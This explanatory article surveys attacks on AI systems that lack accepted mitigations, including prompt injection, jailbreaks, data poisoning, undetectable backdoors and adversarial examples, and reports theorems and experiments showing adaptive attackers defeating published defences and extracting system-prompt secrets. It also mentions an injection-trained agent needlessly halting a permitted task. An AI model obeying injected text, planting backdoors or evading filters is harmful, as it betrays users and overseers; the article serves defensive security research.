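# Attacks on AI systems that have no accepted mitigation

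## What counts as an attack without an accepted mitigation

Most modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems get their behaviour from data. A developer trains a model on many examples and then deploys it to turn new inputs into outputs, such as a label for a photograph, a reply to a question or, in the case of an agent (a model that acts through tools such as email), an action. Attackers can corrupt the training examples or feed the deployed model inputs that make it misbehave. The field that studies these attacks, adversarial machine learning, has its roots in work on spam filters and computer worms in the 2000s and has grown very fast. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2, reports more than 11,000 papers from 2021 to July 2024.

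For some of these attacks, defenders have only partial defences, none of which the security profession accepts as a fix. This section describes the attacks first and then, for comparison, an older security problem that does have a fix.

### The attacks

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. An attacker may want to disable the system, make it give wrong results, or extract private information. With generative models, which produce text or images, an attacker may also want to bypass the restrictions set by the models' makers.

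Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. It works on deployed models, mainly large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who wants an application to do something its developer did not intend. A harmless example is a customer getting a bank's help assistant to write limericks. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the system and places the text in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the user is often the victim. For example, a job applicant could hide a line of text in a CV that instructs the recruiter's screening model to approve the CV. This example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security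 Centre (NCSC).

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards forbid. Again the attacker is the user and the model is already in service, but the purpose is misuse. For example, a pupil might persuade a homework tutor designed to give only hints to write the whole essay. Jailbreaks are hard to distinguish from direct prompt injection, and NIST's taxonomy classes both as direct prompting attacks. Roughly, a jailbreak gets past a safety restriction, while an injection overrides an application's instructions.

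In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, or the material it looks up while answering, to change its behaviour. Anyone who can contribute to that data could be an attacker, including the owner of a website that a developer copies for training, or any member of the public if the system keeps learning from its users. Some attackers want to make the model worse in general, and others want to change its answers on a few chosen subjects. The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from its conversations there. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down.

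A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The attacker typically plants it during training, by poisoning the data or by publishing a ready-made model for others to build on, and exploits it after deployment by presenting the trigger. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reprints a 2017 research example in which a model mistakes a stop sign with a small yellow square on it for a speed limit sign. The model behaves normally when the square is absent, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor.

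An adversarial example is an input altered, often slightly, so that a model misjudges it. NIST calls the attack evasion. The attacker needs only some control over what a deployed model receives, and might use it to get an unwanted email past a spam filter. Smith and Ingram reproduce the standard illustration, from 2013, in which a model labels a photograph of a school bus as an ostrich because the photograph has been overlaid with noise too faint for a person to notice.

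Model extraction copies a model's abilities without changing its behaviour. A customer or competitor with ordinary access asks a deployed model many questions and uses the answers to build the copy. Training a small translation program on the output of a paid translation service is a small-scale example. The attacker may only want the copy, but Vassilev and colleagues note that extraction is often a step towards other attacks, because an attacker who knows a model's inner workings can attack it more effectively.

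Experts draw the boundaries between types of attack differently. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists eleven types and criticizes NIST's scheme for putting the same attack under several headings. For example, a tampered document in a company's reference library looks like data poisoning if it supplies false facts and like indirect prompt injection if it supplies instructions. NIST puts the research on such documents under indirect prompt injection.

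### What a fix looks like

Many websites keep their records in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. When a visitor types a name into a search box, the site's software writes a command containing that name and sends it to the database. If the software pastes the name directly into the command, a visitor can type fragments of SQL instead of a name, and the database will treat them as part of the command. This attack, called SQL injection, can let an outsider read or change an entire database.

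Here are two ways to write the same look-up, first the unsafe one and then the safe one:

```
"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + typed_text + "'"
"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?"   (typed_text travels separately)
```

In the first line, the typed text becomes part of the command before the database reads it. In the second, the database receives a complete command with a question mark as a placeholder, and receives the typed text separately as a value to compare, so nothing the visitor types can change the command. If someone types a line of SQL, the database searches for a customer with that name and finds none. Programmers call this a parameterised query, and according to David C, it removes the underlying confusion between data and instructions.

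Even so, the web took a long time to adopt it. Researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s. David C says the attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had dealt with the risk. A decade of compromises and data leaks then led to better defaults in programming tools, and the attack is now rare on websites. David C fears the same will happen with prompt injection as companies build language models into most of their applications.

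Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection to SQL injection because in both, data and instructions arrive through the same channel. David C agrees about this flaw and accepts that the attacks are superficially similar, but calls the comparison dangerous because it encourages developers to expect an equivalent of the parameterised query. A language model processes everything it reads as one sequence of text, with no separate place for untrusted input.

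### Four tests

An accepted mitigation is a defence that practitioners and official bodies agree removes a class of attack when applied correctly. The parameterised query qualifies, and its merits suggest four tests for anything else that someone offers as a fix:

1. Whole class: it stops every attack of the type, including variants that nobody has tried yet.
2. Informed attackers: it still works against people who know how it works and adjust their attacks.
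3. Usefulness: it costs the system little of what makes it worth having. A chatbot that refuses every request is safe from jailbreaks, and worthless.
4. Endorsement: standards and official guidance recommend it as a fix, and not just as one helpful measure among several.

Informed attackers have broken many proposed defences. Vassilev and colleagues describe how researchers have repeatedly published defences against adversarial examples after testing them on fairly weak attacks, and stronger attacks then broke them. They want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves. Endorsement partly follows from passing the other three tests and tends to come later, so a good new defence could fail this test for a while. It is still worth having as a separate test because someone other than the seller then judges the product.

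The words "when applied correctly" also exclude attacks that succeed only because people did not use an available mitigation. For example, SQL injection can still work against a website whose programmers never adopted parameterised queries. AI systems have this problem too. Smith and Ingram report that in early 2024 investigators found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The models exploited a file format that can run hidden code when someone opens the file. Digital signatures and safe-loading settings reduce that risk considerably, and much of the problem comes from developers who do not use them.

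The table below applies the tests to each attack. It draws on the limits that Vassilev and colleagues describe and, for indirect prompt injection, also on David C. Every defence in the table fails the endorsement test because NIST presents none of them as complete, so the last column gives the other test that each defence most clearly fails.

| Attack | Best partial defence | Test it fails |
|---|---|---|
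| Direct prompt injection | Training and formatting that set the developer's instructions above the user's, with monitoring | Informed attackers: leading models of early 2025 remained highly vulnerable |
| Indirect prompt injection | System-level defence, meaning ordinary code that limits what the model can do after reading untrusted text | Whole class: it limits the damage, but attackers can still hijack the model. Strict limits also cost usefulness |
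| Jailbreak | Safety training, plus separate models that screen requests and answers | Informed attackers: the screening models are open to attack too, and may fail on the same inputs |
| Data poisoning | Checking the origin and integrity of data, and filtering out suspicious examples | Whole class: integrity checks miss data that was bad from the start, and filters struggle with very large collections |
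| Backdoor | Inspecting the finished model for triggers, then repairing or retraining it | Whole class: most methods assume a fixed trigger in an image classifier |
| Adversarial example | Adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked inputs with their correct labels | Usefulness: accuracy on ordinary inputs usually falls, and training costs more |
| Model extraction | Limiting the number of queries and watching for suspicious ones | Informed attackers: determined and well-funded ones get round the limits |

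Mitigations fall short in different ways. Randomised smoothing, a defence against adversarial examples, comes with a mathematical guarantee. It adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common verdict. The guarantee covers only some inputs and only changes below a certain size, and the method lowers accuracy. System-level defences against indirect prompt injection are designed on the assumption that the model will sometimes obey the wrong person, and they limit the harm it can do when that happens. A company that relies on them still has to manage the residual risk, and David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate it.

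The tests also don't measure how much a defence helps. A defence that stops 99 attempts in 100 fails the first test but may still be well worth having. Vassilev and colleagues similarly argue that testing models before release can close off many routes of attack and make a successful attack take more resources than some attackers will spend.

### NIST's verdict

NIST made the best-known official statement on the matter on 4 January 2024, when it announced an earlier edition of the taxonomy: "No foolproof method exists as yet for protecting AI from misdirection". It told developers and users to be wary of anyone who claimed otherwise. Apostol Vassilev, a co-author, said such people "are selling snake oil".

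That was a long time ago in this field, so the later edition matters more. Vassilev and colleagues published it in March 2025, and it was still current in early December 2026. It has new material on agents and on the supply of models and data, but its conclusion is much the same. Vassilev and colleagues write that for indirect prompt injection, "current mitigations do not offer full protection against all attacker techniques", and they suggest that designers plan for such attacks wherever a model reads untrusted material. They describe designing models that resist adversarial examples while staying accurate as an open problem, and call for more research on backdoors.

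They also give a general reason, the lack of security proofs. Modern cryptography often relies on algorithms that mathematicians can prove secure under stated conditions, but no comparable proofs exist for the learning algorithms in wide use. Developers therefore adopt defences because they seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

Differential privacy is an exception to this verdict. This training method uses random noise to limit how much anyone can learn about a single record, which gives a provable bound on attacks that try to recover the training data or find out whether a given person's record was in it. It reduces accuracy somewhat and offers no guarantee against model extraction. But it shows that a provable defence against an attack on machine learning is possible, at least where someone can define precisely what the attacker must not learn.

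Practitioners' guidance also suggests that prompt injection has no accepted mitigation. OWASP is an open-source security community that ranks the main risks to software. Its 2025 list for applications that use language models called it "unclear if there are fool-proof methods of prevention" for prompt injection. The new list (OWASP, 2026) still ranks prompt injection first and includes data and model poisoning in the top ten, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. A high rank does not necessarily mean many victims, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* points out that the record of real incidents is fairly short.

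## Theoretical arguments that a complete defence is impossible

David C's case against a complete fix for prompt injection starts from how a language model works. The model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts which token is most likely to come next. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Parameterised queries stop SQL injection because a database handles data and instructions differently, so programmers can keep them apart.
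2. A language model handles every token in the same way, whoever wrote it.
3. Developers therefore have no boundary inside the model to enforce, and prompt injection may never have a fix like the one for SQL injection.

Developers have tried to supply the missing boundary by training models to put the developer's instructions first, or by placing markers around untrusted text. David C objects that these methods impose a distinction on a technology that doesn't have one. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan agree, writing in an essay that Simon Willison (2025) quotes that "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges" and that attackers can imitate any marker, because a marker is only more text. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, gave the same diagnosis at a security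 conference in June 2026.

This is a strong argument about today's chatbots, but it isn't a proof, and David C claims only "a good chance" that no proper fix will come. The second premise describes current designs and could stop being true. The argument also doesn't establish how often attacks will succeed, since an office worker who reads both a manager's memo and a stranger's letter usually knows which one to obey.

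### The confused deputy

David C thinks the confused deputy, another old security problem, is a better comparison. A confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Suppose a company's report server can write to any folder, and a junior employee asks it to save a report over the payroll file. The employee isn't allowed to change that file, but the server is, so it overwrites the file. Programmers can fix this by having the server check the employee's permissions before it acts.

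That fix works only if the server can identify who made a request. An agent that reads its owner's email often can't do this, because the owner's request and a stranger's message end up in one sequence of tokens, and the model's next action may be a response to either. This is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of waiting for a complete solution.

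The argument applies to the model but not necessarily to the system around it. David C recommends that a model's privileges drop to those of a given party while it processes that party's material, a rule that came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do. This is much the same as the classical fix, with ordinary software doing the checking.

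### Separating instructions from data inside the model

Researchers have also tried to change the model itself. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the word "delete" normally gets the same embedding wherever it appears. In *ASIDE* (2025), software outside the model labels each token as instruction or data according to its source, and the model rotates the embeddings of all data tokens by a fixed amount. "Delete" therefore has a different embedding in a web page than in a user's request. An attacker can't forge the label by typing something, because the label isn't text. The method works with any model that starts with an embedding step.

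So the second premise of David C's argument need not hold for every model. But *ASIDE* offers weaker protection than a parameterised query, which prevents a database from executing data as commands. The rotation only makes the distinction between instructions and data available to the model's later layers, which must still learn in training not to follow commands in the data. The method also assumes that designers can fix the roles in advance, for example by always labelling external files as data. That is awkward when a user asks an agent to follow the steps in a manual.

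Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that separating instructions from data wouldn't be enough even if it worked. They use contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which the norms of a setting determine whether a flow of information is acceptable. For example, a patient's test results may go to the patient's doctor but not to the patient's employer. An attacker can misrepresent such a flow, manipulate the norms or mix several flows together without using anything that looks like a command. They conclude that an attacker can always construct a context in which a forbidden flow looks legitimate, unless the defender tightens the rules and blocks flows that really are legitimate.

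A fraudster could send a false invoice to an AI assistant that pays invoices. The invoice contains only an amount and an account number, with no instructions, so even perfect labelling would not stop the fraud. Agents that act on what they read will probably always be open to this sort of deception, as human clerks are. But parameterised queries are still accepted as a defence against SQL injection, even though they don't stop people from typing false names into a form. Whether the dilemma rules out a fix for prompt injection depends on whether the term covers every lie that misleads an agent, or only text that the agent obeys when it should not.

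### Proofs about jailbreaks and filters

Several groups have tried to replace these informal arguments with theorems, mostly about jailbreaks. Separating instructions from data does not help against jailbreaks, because the attacker is the user, who is entitled to give instructions.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part:

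P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Wolf and colleagues treat a language model's probability distribution over texts as a mixture of a good part and a bad part. Safety training makes the bad part's share small before any prompt is given. The model adapts to its prompt, however, so text that is more typical of the bad part increases that part's share. They prove that if the two parts are distinct enough and the bad part's initial share is above zero, some prompt will make the model behave almost entirely like the bad part.

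Making α smaller gives only limited protection. Under the theorem's assumptions, each further sentence multiplies the odds, so the required prompt length grows roughly with the logarithm of 1/α. Cutting α from one in a thousand to one in a million only about doubles that length. Wolf and colleagues also prove that neither a fixed protective prompt nor picking the best of several answers can guarantee good behaviour.

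The theorem depends on the assumption that a model is a mixture of two parts that stay distinct however long the conversation gets. Wolf and colleagues found some support for this in experiments on Meta's LLaMA models, but a real model may not divide so neatly. The theorem also doesn't apply if a developer removes a behaviour completely, though it is hard to see how anyone would confirm that α is exactly zero. Finally, the theorem covers only a model on its own, not a service in which a separate program monitors the conversation and can end it.

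Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, examine that kind of outside help, particularly filters that judge text by its meaning. Their first argument uses Rice's theorem, which shows that no general procedure can decide what an arbitrary program will do. No filter can therefore recognise every harmful program. They concede that the theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory.

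The second argument works for texts of limited length. Suppose a model can put its answer into any reversible code the user specifies, and a filter can check only the encoded answer. Forbidden content is still forbidden in code, since the user can decode it. But any innocent-looking answer could then be forbidden content in code, so a filter that must never let forbidden content through has to block every answer.

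The logic is sound, and the first supposition has become more realistic since 2023 as models have got better at following long procedures and running code. The second is easier to avoid. A filter that also reads the user's request may notice that the user is asking for coded answers, and Glukhov and colleagues say they have no equivalent proof for filters on inputs. A company can also restrict a model to a list of approved answers, though this makes it much less useful. But they point out that a user may request harmless pieces separately and assemble them later, which a filter on single answers will miss. They recommend treating this as a computer security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users.

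In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove that a defence that rewrites prompts before the model reads them can't do all three of the following: leave safe prompts unchanged, make every prompt safe, and be continuous (give similar prompts similar rewrites). Suppose every prompt has a danger score and only those scoring below 0.5 are safe. The defence must leave prompts scoring 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on unchanged. By continuity, it must also leave unchanged a prompt at the limit of such a series, which scores exactly 0.5 and so isn't safe.

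Bhatt and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, which leaves only its scope in question. A prompt exactly on the safety threshold would do little harm, and to show that clearly unsafe prompts also survive the defence, they need to assume that danger rises steeply near the threshold. The theorem doesn't cover filters that simply refuse suspicious prompts, because such filters aren't continuous. Bhatt and colleagues also exclude safety training, changes to the model's architecture, filters on outputs and human review, so the result leaves out most of the defences companies use.

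### "Impossible in the general case"

Schneier (31 July 2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, "We know that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case." A reader, A Nonny Bunny, replied that the paper Schneier cited was about jailbreaks and didn't prove this. The reader thought it might always be possible to confuse models with a single undifferentiated stream of tokens to some degree, but that other architectures seemed possible.

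The paper was probably Vassilev (2025), *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, by the NIST scientist who co-wrote the agency's taxonomy. It fits the reader's description, and NIST had publicised it seven weeks earlier as a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. A less likely candidate is *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which describes automatically generated jailbreaks. Schneier had discussed such jailbreaks as prompt injection in *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks*. But according to Willison (2023), the 2023 paper claimed only that it is "unclear whether such behavior can ever be fully patched", not that a full patch is impossible.

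Vassilev's proof adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. This argument has a gap. The unprovable statement is "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", where x is an adversarial prompt. It concerns the length of the shortest program that could print the prompt, and a guardrail can block the prompt without determining that length. The conclusion also needs some condition about usefulness, since blocking every prompt would stop every jailbreak.

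Vassilev's informal argument, that language is ambiguous, is more convincing. A question about how people break bank encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief. A filter based only on the text will sometimes misclassify such questions, and stricter rules will block more legitimate ones.

If the paper is Vassilev's, the reader therefore seems to be right on both points. Schneier himself has allowed for better designs. In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier (2024) predicted that a researcher would one day work out how to separate data from commands, and in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) wrote that resistance "requires fundamental advances in AI science". His claim about the "general case" is easier to defend as a judgement about current models than as a theorem about all possible ones.

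### Backdoors that no test can find

The strongest results concern backdoors, because those results rest on cryptography. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for judging loan applications. The company hides a backdoor in the model that lets anyone with a secret key learn which small details of an application to change to get it approved.

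"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in any model so that a tester who only submits inputs and reads the answers cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. For certain simple kinds of model, the paper proves that the backdoor stays hidden even from an inspector who has the entire model and its training data, because the trainer has tampered only with the random numbers used in training. Both proofs, like much of cryptography, assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice.

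If buyers can't rule out a backdoor in a model, they also can't certify that it resists adversarial examples. Goldwasser and colleagues show that for a perfectly robust model, there could be a second model that no efficient test can distinguish from it, but in which every input has an adversarial example. They give two proofs. Both assume an attacker who controls the training, and the stronger one covers only networks far simpler than a modern language model.

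However, the bank may not need to find the backdoor. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare removing a backdoor without finding it to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. They start from an old trick for correcting faulty programs. For example, a program might add numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, but give wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To add 7 and 5, a user can pick a random number, such as 62, and have the program compute 7 + 62, which is 69, then 5 − 62, which is 43 modulo 100, and then 69 + 43, which is 12 modulo 100. The program never receives the original question, only random-looking ones that it usually gets right. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

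Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods remove backdoors, even undetectable ones, from some machine learning models. Their proof applies only when the correct answers lie close to a suitable mathematical pattern, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. Addition has such a pattern, but none is known for tasks like replying to an email. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real systems.

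Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that the threat is more limited when attackers don't control the training and can only add examples with poisoned labels, as is often the case. For the backdoor to work, the model must learn from those examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the same rule, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the secret rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

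The defender needs full access to the model and a representative sample of triggers, which may be difficult to get. Kaneko's theorem also doesn't apply to the 2022 constructions, where the trainer hides the backdoor by other means. But it suggests that, for perfectly hidden backdoors, a bank has more to fear from a dishonest supplier than from an outsider who poisons labels.

### From theorems to attack rates

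A proof that some prompt will defeat a model gives no estimate of how many such prompts exist or how long an attacker would need to find one. It applies equally to a model that fails on half of all prompts and to a model that fails on one in a trillion. Schneier could therefore, without contradiction, call prevention impossible in the same post that reported a sharp fall in measured attack rates. Vassilev's proof also does not include a method for finding such prompts. NIST presents the practical goal as making new exploits cost more than attackers can afford.

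Low measured attack success rates don't refute the theorems either. Willison (2026) discussed a case in which 6,000 injection attempts failed. That result would give about 95% confidence that fewer than one in 2,000 attacks would succeed, but only if the attempts were a random sample of all possible attacks. Attackers don't choose at random, and someone with a better method may succeed where thousands failed. An organisation that can undo the damage from an occasional successful attack can reasonably plan around the measured rate. Where a single success could cause irreversible damage, Willison still advises against deploying the system.

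## Experiments that test prompt injection defences against adapting attackers

How often prompt injection succeeds depends heavily on whether the attacker adapts to the defence. A static test uses a fixed list of attacks, written without regard to the defence. An adaptive attacker observes how the defence responds and changes the attack. Many defences that stopped nearly everything in static tests failed badly when researchers tested them against adaptive attackers in 2025 and 2026. Over the same period, some of the newest models became much harder to attack, so the experiments are also evidence about whether training could eventually solve the problem.

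### Three families of defence

Apart from restricting what an AI assistant can do, developers have three main ways to stop it from obeying an indirect prompt injection, such as an instruction in a stranger's email.

Defenders can train the model to ignore commands in outside text. They give it many tasks with planted injections and reward it for finishing the user's task without following the injections. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues explain in *GPT-Red* (2026) that OpenAI trains its models on an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's and both outrank anything in a web page or email. If the training works, the model learns a general rule and can resist attacks that were absent from its training.

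Training against injections can also make a model too suspicious. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent told to change a password, which required a verification code that the agent could look up. The ordinary model fetched the code and finished the job. A model trained against injections stopped and asked the user for the code, although it had been told to finish the job alone. The researchers' own training method avoids most of this excess suspicion. On AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office tasks, it cut the share of test cases in which an injection worked from 39.5% to 1.0%, and the model completed only one percentage point fewer ordinary tasks. But the researchers tested it only against static attacks.

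Marking changes the model's input without changing the model. Spotlighting labels the text so that the model can distinguish the user's words from a third party's, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model continues to follow it. Any developer can add either method to an existing model with little effort. How well they work depends on how reliably the model uses the labels or follows the repeated request.

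Detection puts a separate program, usually a small language model, between the outside text and the assistant. The detector classifies each email or web page and blocks anything that looks like an injection. Examples include Meta's PromptGuard, Google's Model Armor and an academic detector called PIGuard. Stricter settings also block more harmless email. MELON, a less common kind of detector, runs the assistant a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the assistant takes the same action both times, the outside text probably caused it.

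### Why static tests misled

The AgentDojo benchmark (2024) includes a fixed set of injections that anyone building a defence can read. A detector can therefore score well by learning the wording of those particular injections.

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) think the main weakness of all the families above is that they judge whether outside text resembles a known injection, when they should judge whether the agent's next action serves the user's request. An attacker can reword the text as often as necessary, but can't change what the user asked for. He and colleagues tested several defences on a small open model. The most successful attack against each defence worked in 21.7% of cases on average when the attacks were static, and in 41.8% when they were adaptive. The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated,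 because to save money they ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 cases, which they had picked for being vulnerable.

A low attack success rate may also be due to the model rather than the defence. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence followed AgentDojo's standard injection in only 0.3% of cases, so any defence added to it would have appeared to work in that test.

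### *The Attacker Moves Second*

The best-known experiment on this problem is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025). Fourteen researchers, many of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

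Nasr and colleagues attacked the defences with several automated methods and also held a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They gave the automated attackers plenty of computing power and, for some defences, full knowledge of the design. This is normal in security research, because a defence should still work when attackers know how it is built. They wanted to find out whether each defence could fail, and did not try to measure the resources an attack would require.

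Adaptive attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Static attacks on AgentDojo had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 96% of scenarios. StruQ, another training method, failed in every case. The table gives results for the marking and detection defences on AgentDojo, each used with two models. An adaptive attack counts as successful in a scenario if any of up to 800 tries worked.

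| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static → adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static → adaptive | Ordinary tasks completed by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI's detector | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 39% |
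| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 39% |

The GPT-5 Mini results show most clearly what static tests miss. The static attacks never worked on this model, with or without a defence, so they gave the same perfect score to eight systems whose failure rates under adaptive attack ranged from 47% to 81%. A few defences did help against the adaptive attacks, and Spotlighting and PIGuard each cut the attacker's success rate on GPT-5 Mini by more than a third. PIGuard was also the most resistant defence for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the model completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. Nasr and colleagues believe that attackers with a larger budget would have beaten GPT-5 Mini as well.

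Human contestants did better than the automated attacks. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one contestant succeeded in every one, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. But the great majority of contestants' attempts failed. Against GPT-5 Mini with spotlighting, for example, fewer than 1% of submissions worked. A vendor could truthfully advertise that this system stops 99% of attacks, even though attackers broke it.

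The study's models are now more than a year old. It tested some defences on different tasks, so its figures can't be used to rank all twelve. It also left out designs such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's plan before the agent reads any outside text, because the attacks were certain to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios.

### Weaker attackers, vaguer requests and web pages

Few real attackers have the resources of three AI companies. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences against an attacker with far fewer resources. It didn't know which defence it was facing, learned only whether its attempts had worked, and had six rounds to improve. PIGuard, which had blocked every static attack, let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones when it protected GPT-4o-mini, but only 4.6% when it protected Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nasr and colleagues found much higher rates. The two studies used different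 models and scoring, but detectors probably protect better against casual attackers than against determined ones.

Ma and colleagues also found that the attack's success depends heavily on the user's own request. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack worked in 17.3% of cases when the request specified everything, such as a change of address with the new address included. It worked in 54.2% of cases when the request left the action itself to outside text, such as "do everything on my to-do list". When the user has told the agent to follow whatever a document says, text that an attacker adds to the document doesn't have to look like an injection. This is a serious problem for agents because people use them largely to avoid spelling out every step.

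Agents that browse the web by looking at screenshots have similar problems. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested defences against deceptive pop-ups, using a small open model as the agent. Adaptive attacks succeeded in about 92% of runs on average. With one detector in place, fixed attacks succeeded in 15.9% of runs and adaptive attacks in 80.6%.

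Zhang and colleagues then retrained another detector on their attack pages. It caught all of them, but it also flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 76.7% for another, up from 1.1% for both. The detector seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. The pages it caught were the ones it had trained on, so its perfect score is also a static result.

### The output filter that leaked nothing

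*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) covers a narrower problem. Developers sometimes put passwords or access codes in a chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions that users don't see, and users try to make the chatbot reveal them through direct prompt injection.

The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters off, a system prompt containing three secrets. An automated attacker then sent ten messages per round and learned from the replies. The researchers tested nine configurations, ranging from no defence to every defence at once, with more than 20,000 attacks in all.

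Most of the defences looked good for the first 25 rounds but failed in longer runs. A filter on users' messages lasted 39 rounds before a severe leak, and written rules against revealing secrets lasted 49. Markers around the user's text lasted 84 rounds, a written ranking of instructions 247, and a version of prompt sandwiching 277. Prompt sandwiching leaked something in 0.4% of attacks in the short test and 3.8% in the long one.

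Only the configurations with an output filter never leaked. The filter compares each reply with the system prompt and blocks the reply if it contains any of the same text. An attacker may be able to persuade a model to reveal a password, but persuasion doesn't work on the filter because it is ordinary code. The researchers tested it with 15,000 attacks, half against the filter alone and half against the filter combined with all the other defences.

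This result is weaker than it looks, because the program that scored the leaks worked in much the same way as the filter. It counted a leak only if the reply contained a secret, the chatbot's name or a passage of the prompt word for word. If a paraphrased or encoded secret got past the filter, the scoring program would miss it too. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs have this limitation. The score of zero therefore shows that the filter reliably blocks exact copies, but leaks in other forms may have gone uncounted.

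The other defences combined also did better than the paper's headline suggests. With every defence except the output filter switched on, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst scored 0.10 on a scale where revealing a single secret scored 0.30. By the researchers' own measure, no secret leaked in that configuration either.

An output filter suits information that a developer can list in advance, such as an access code. A developer can't list everything private in a user's mailbox, and a filter on replies can't stop an agent from deleting a file or paying a false invoice. The study didn't test agents or indirect injection. Most of its authors work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, and the paper recommends the company's product. Its most useful advice is to keep secrets out of prompts, which doesn't require buying a product.

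### GPT-Red

In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models. The company trained GPT-Red and a group of defending models against each other. GPT-Red earned a reward when an injection worked, and the defenders earned one when they resisted and still finished the user's task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks, which became training material for the defenders. According to Wallace and colleagues, this took a similar amount of computing power to what OpenAI uses for the later stages of training a production model. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use.

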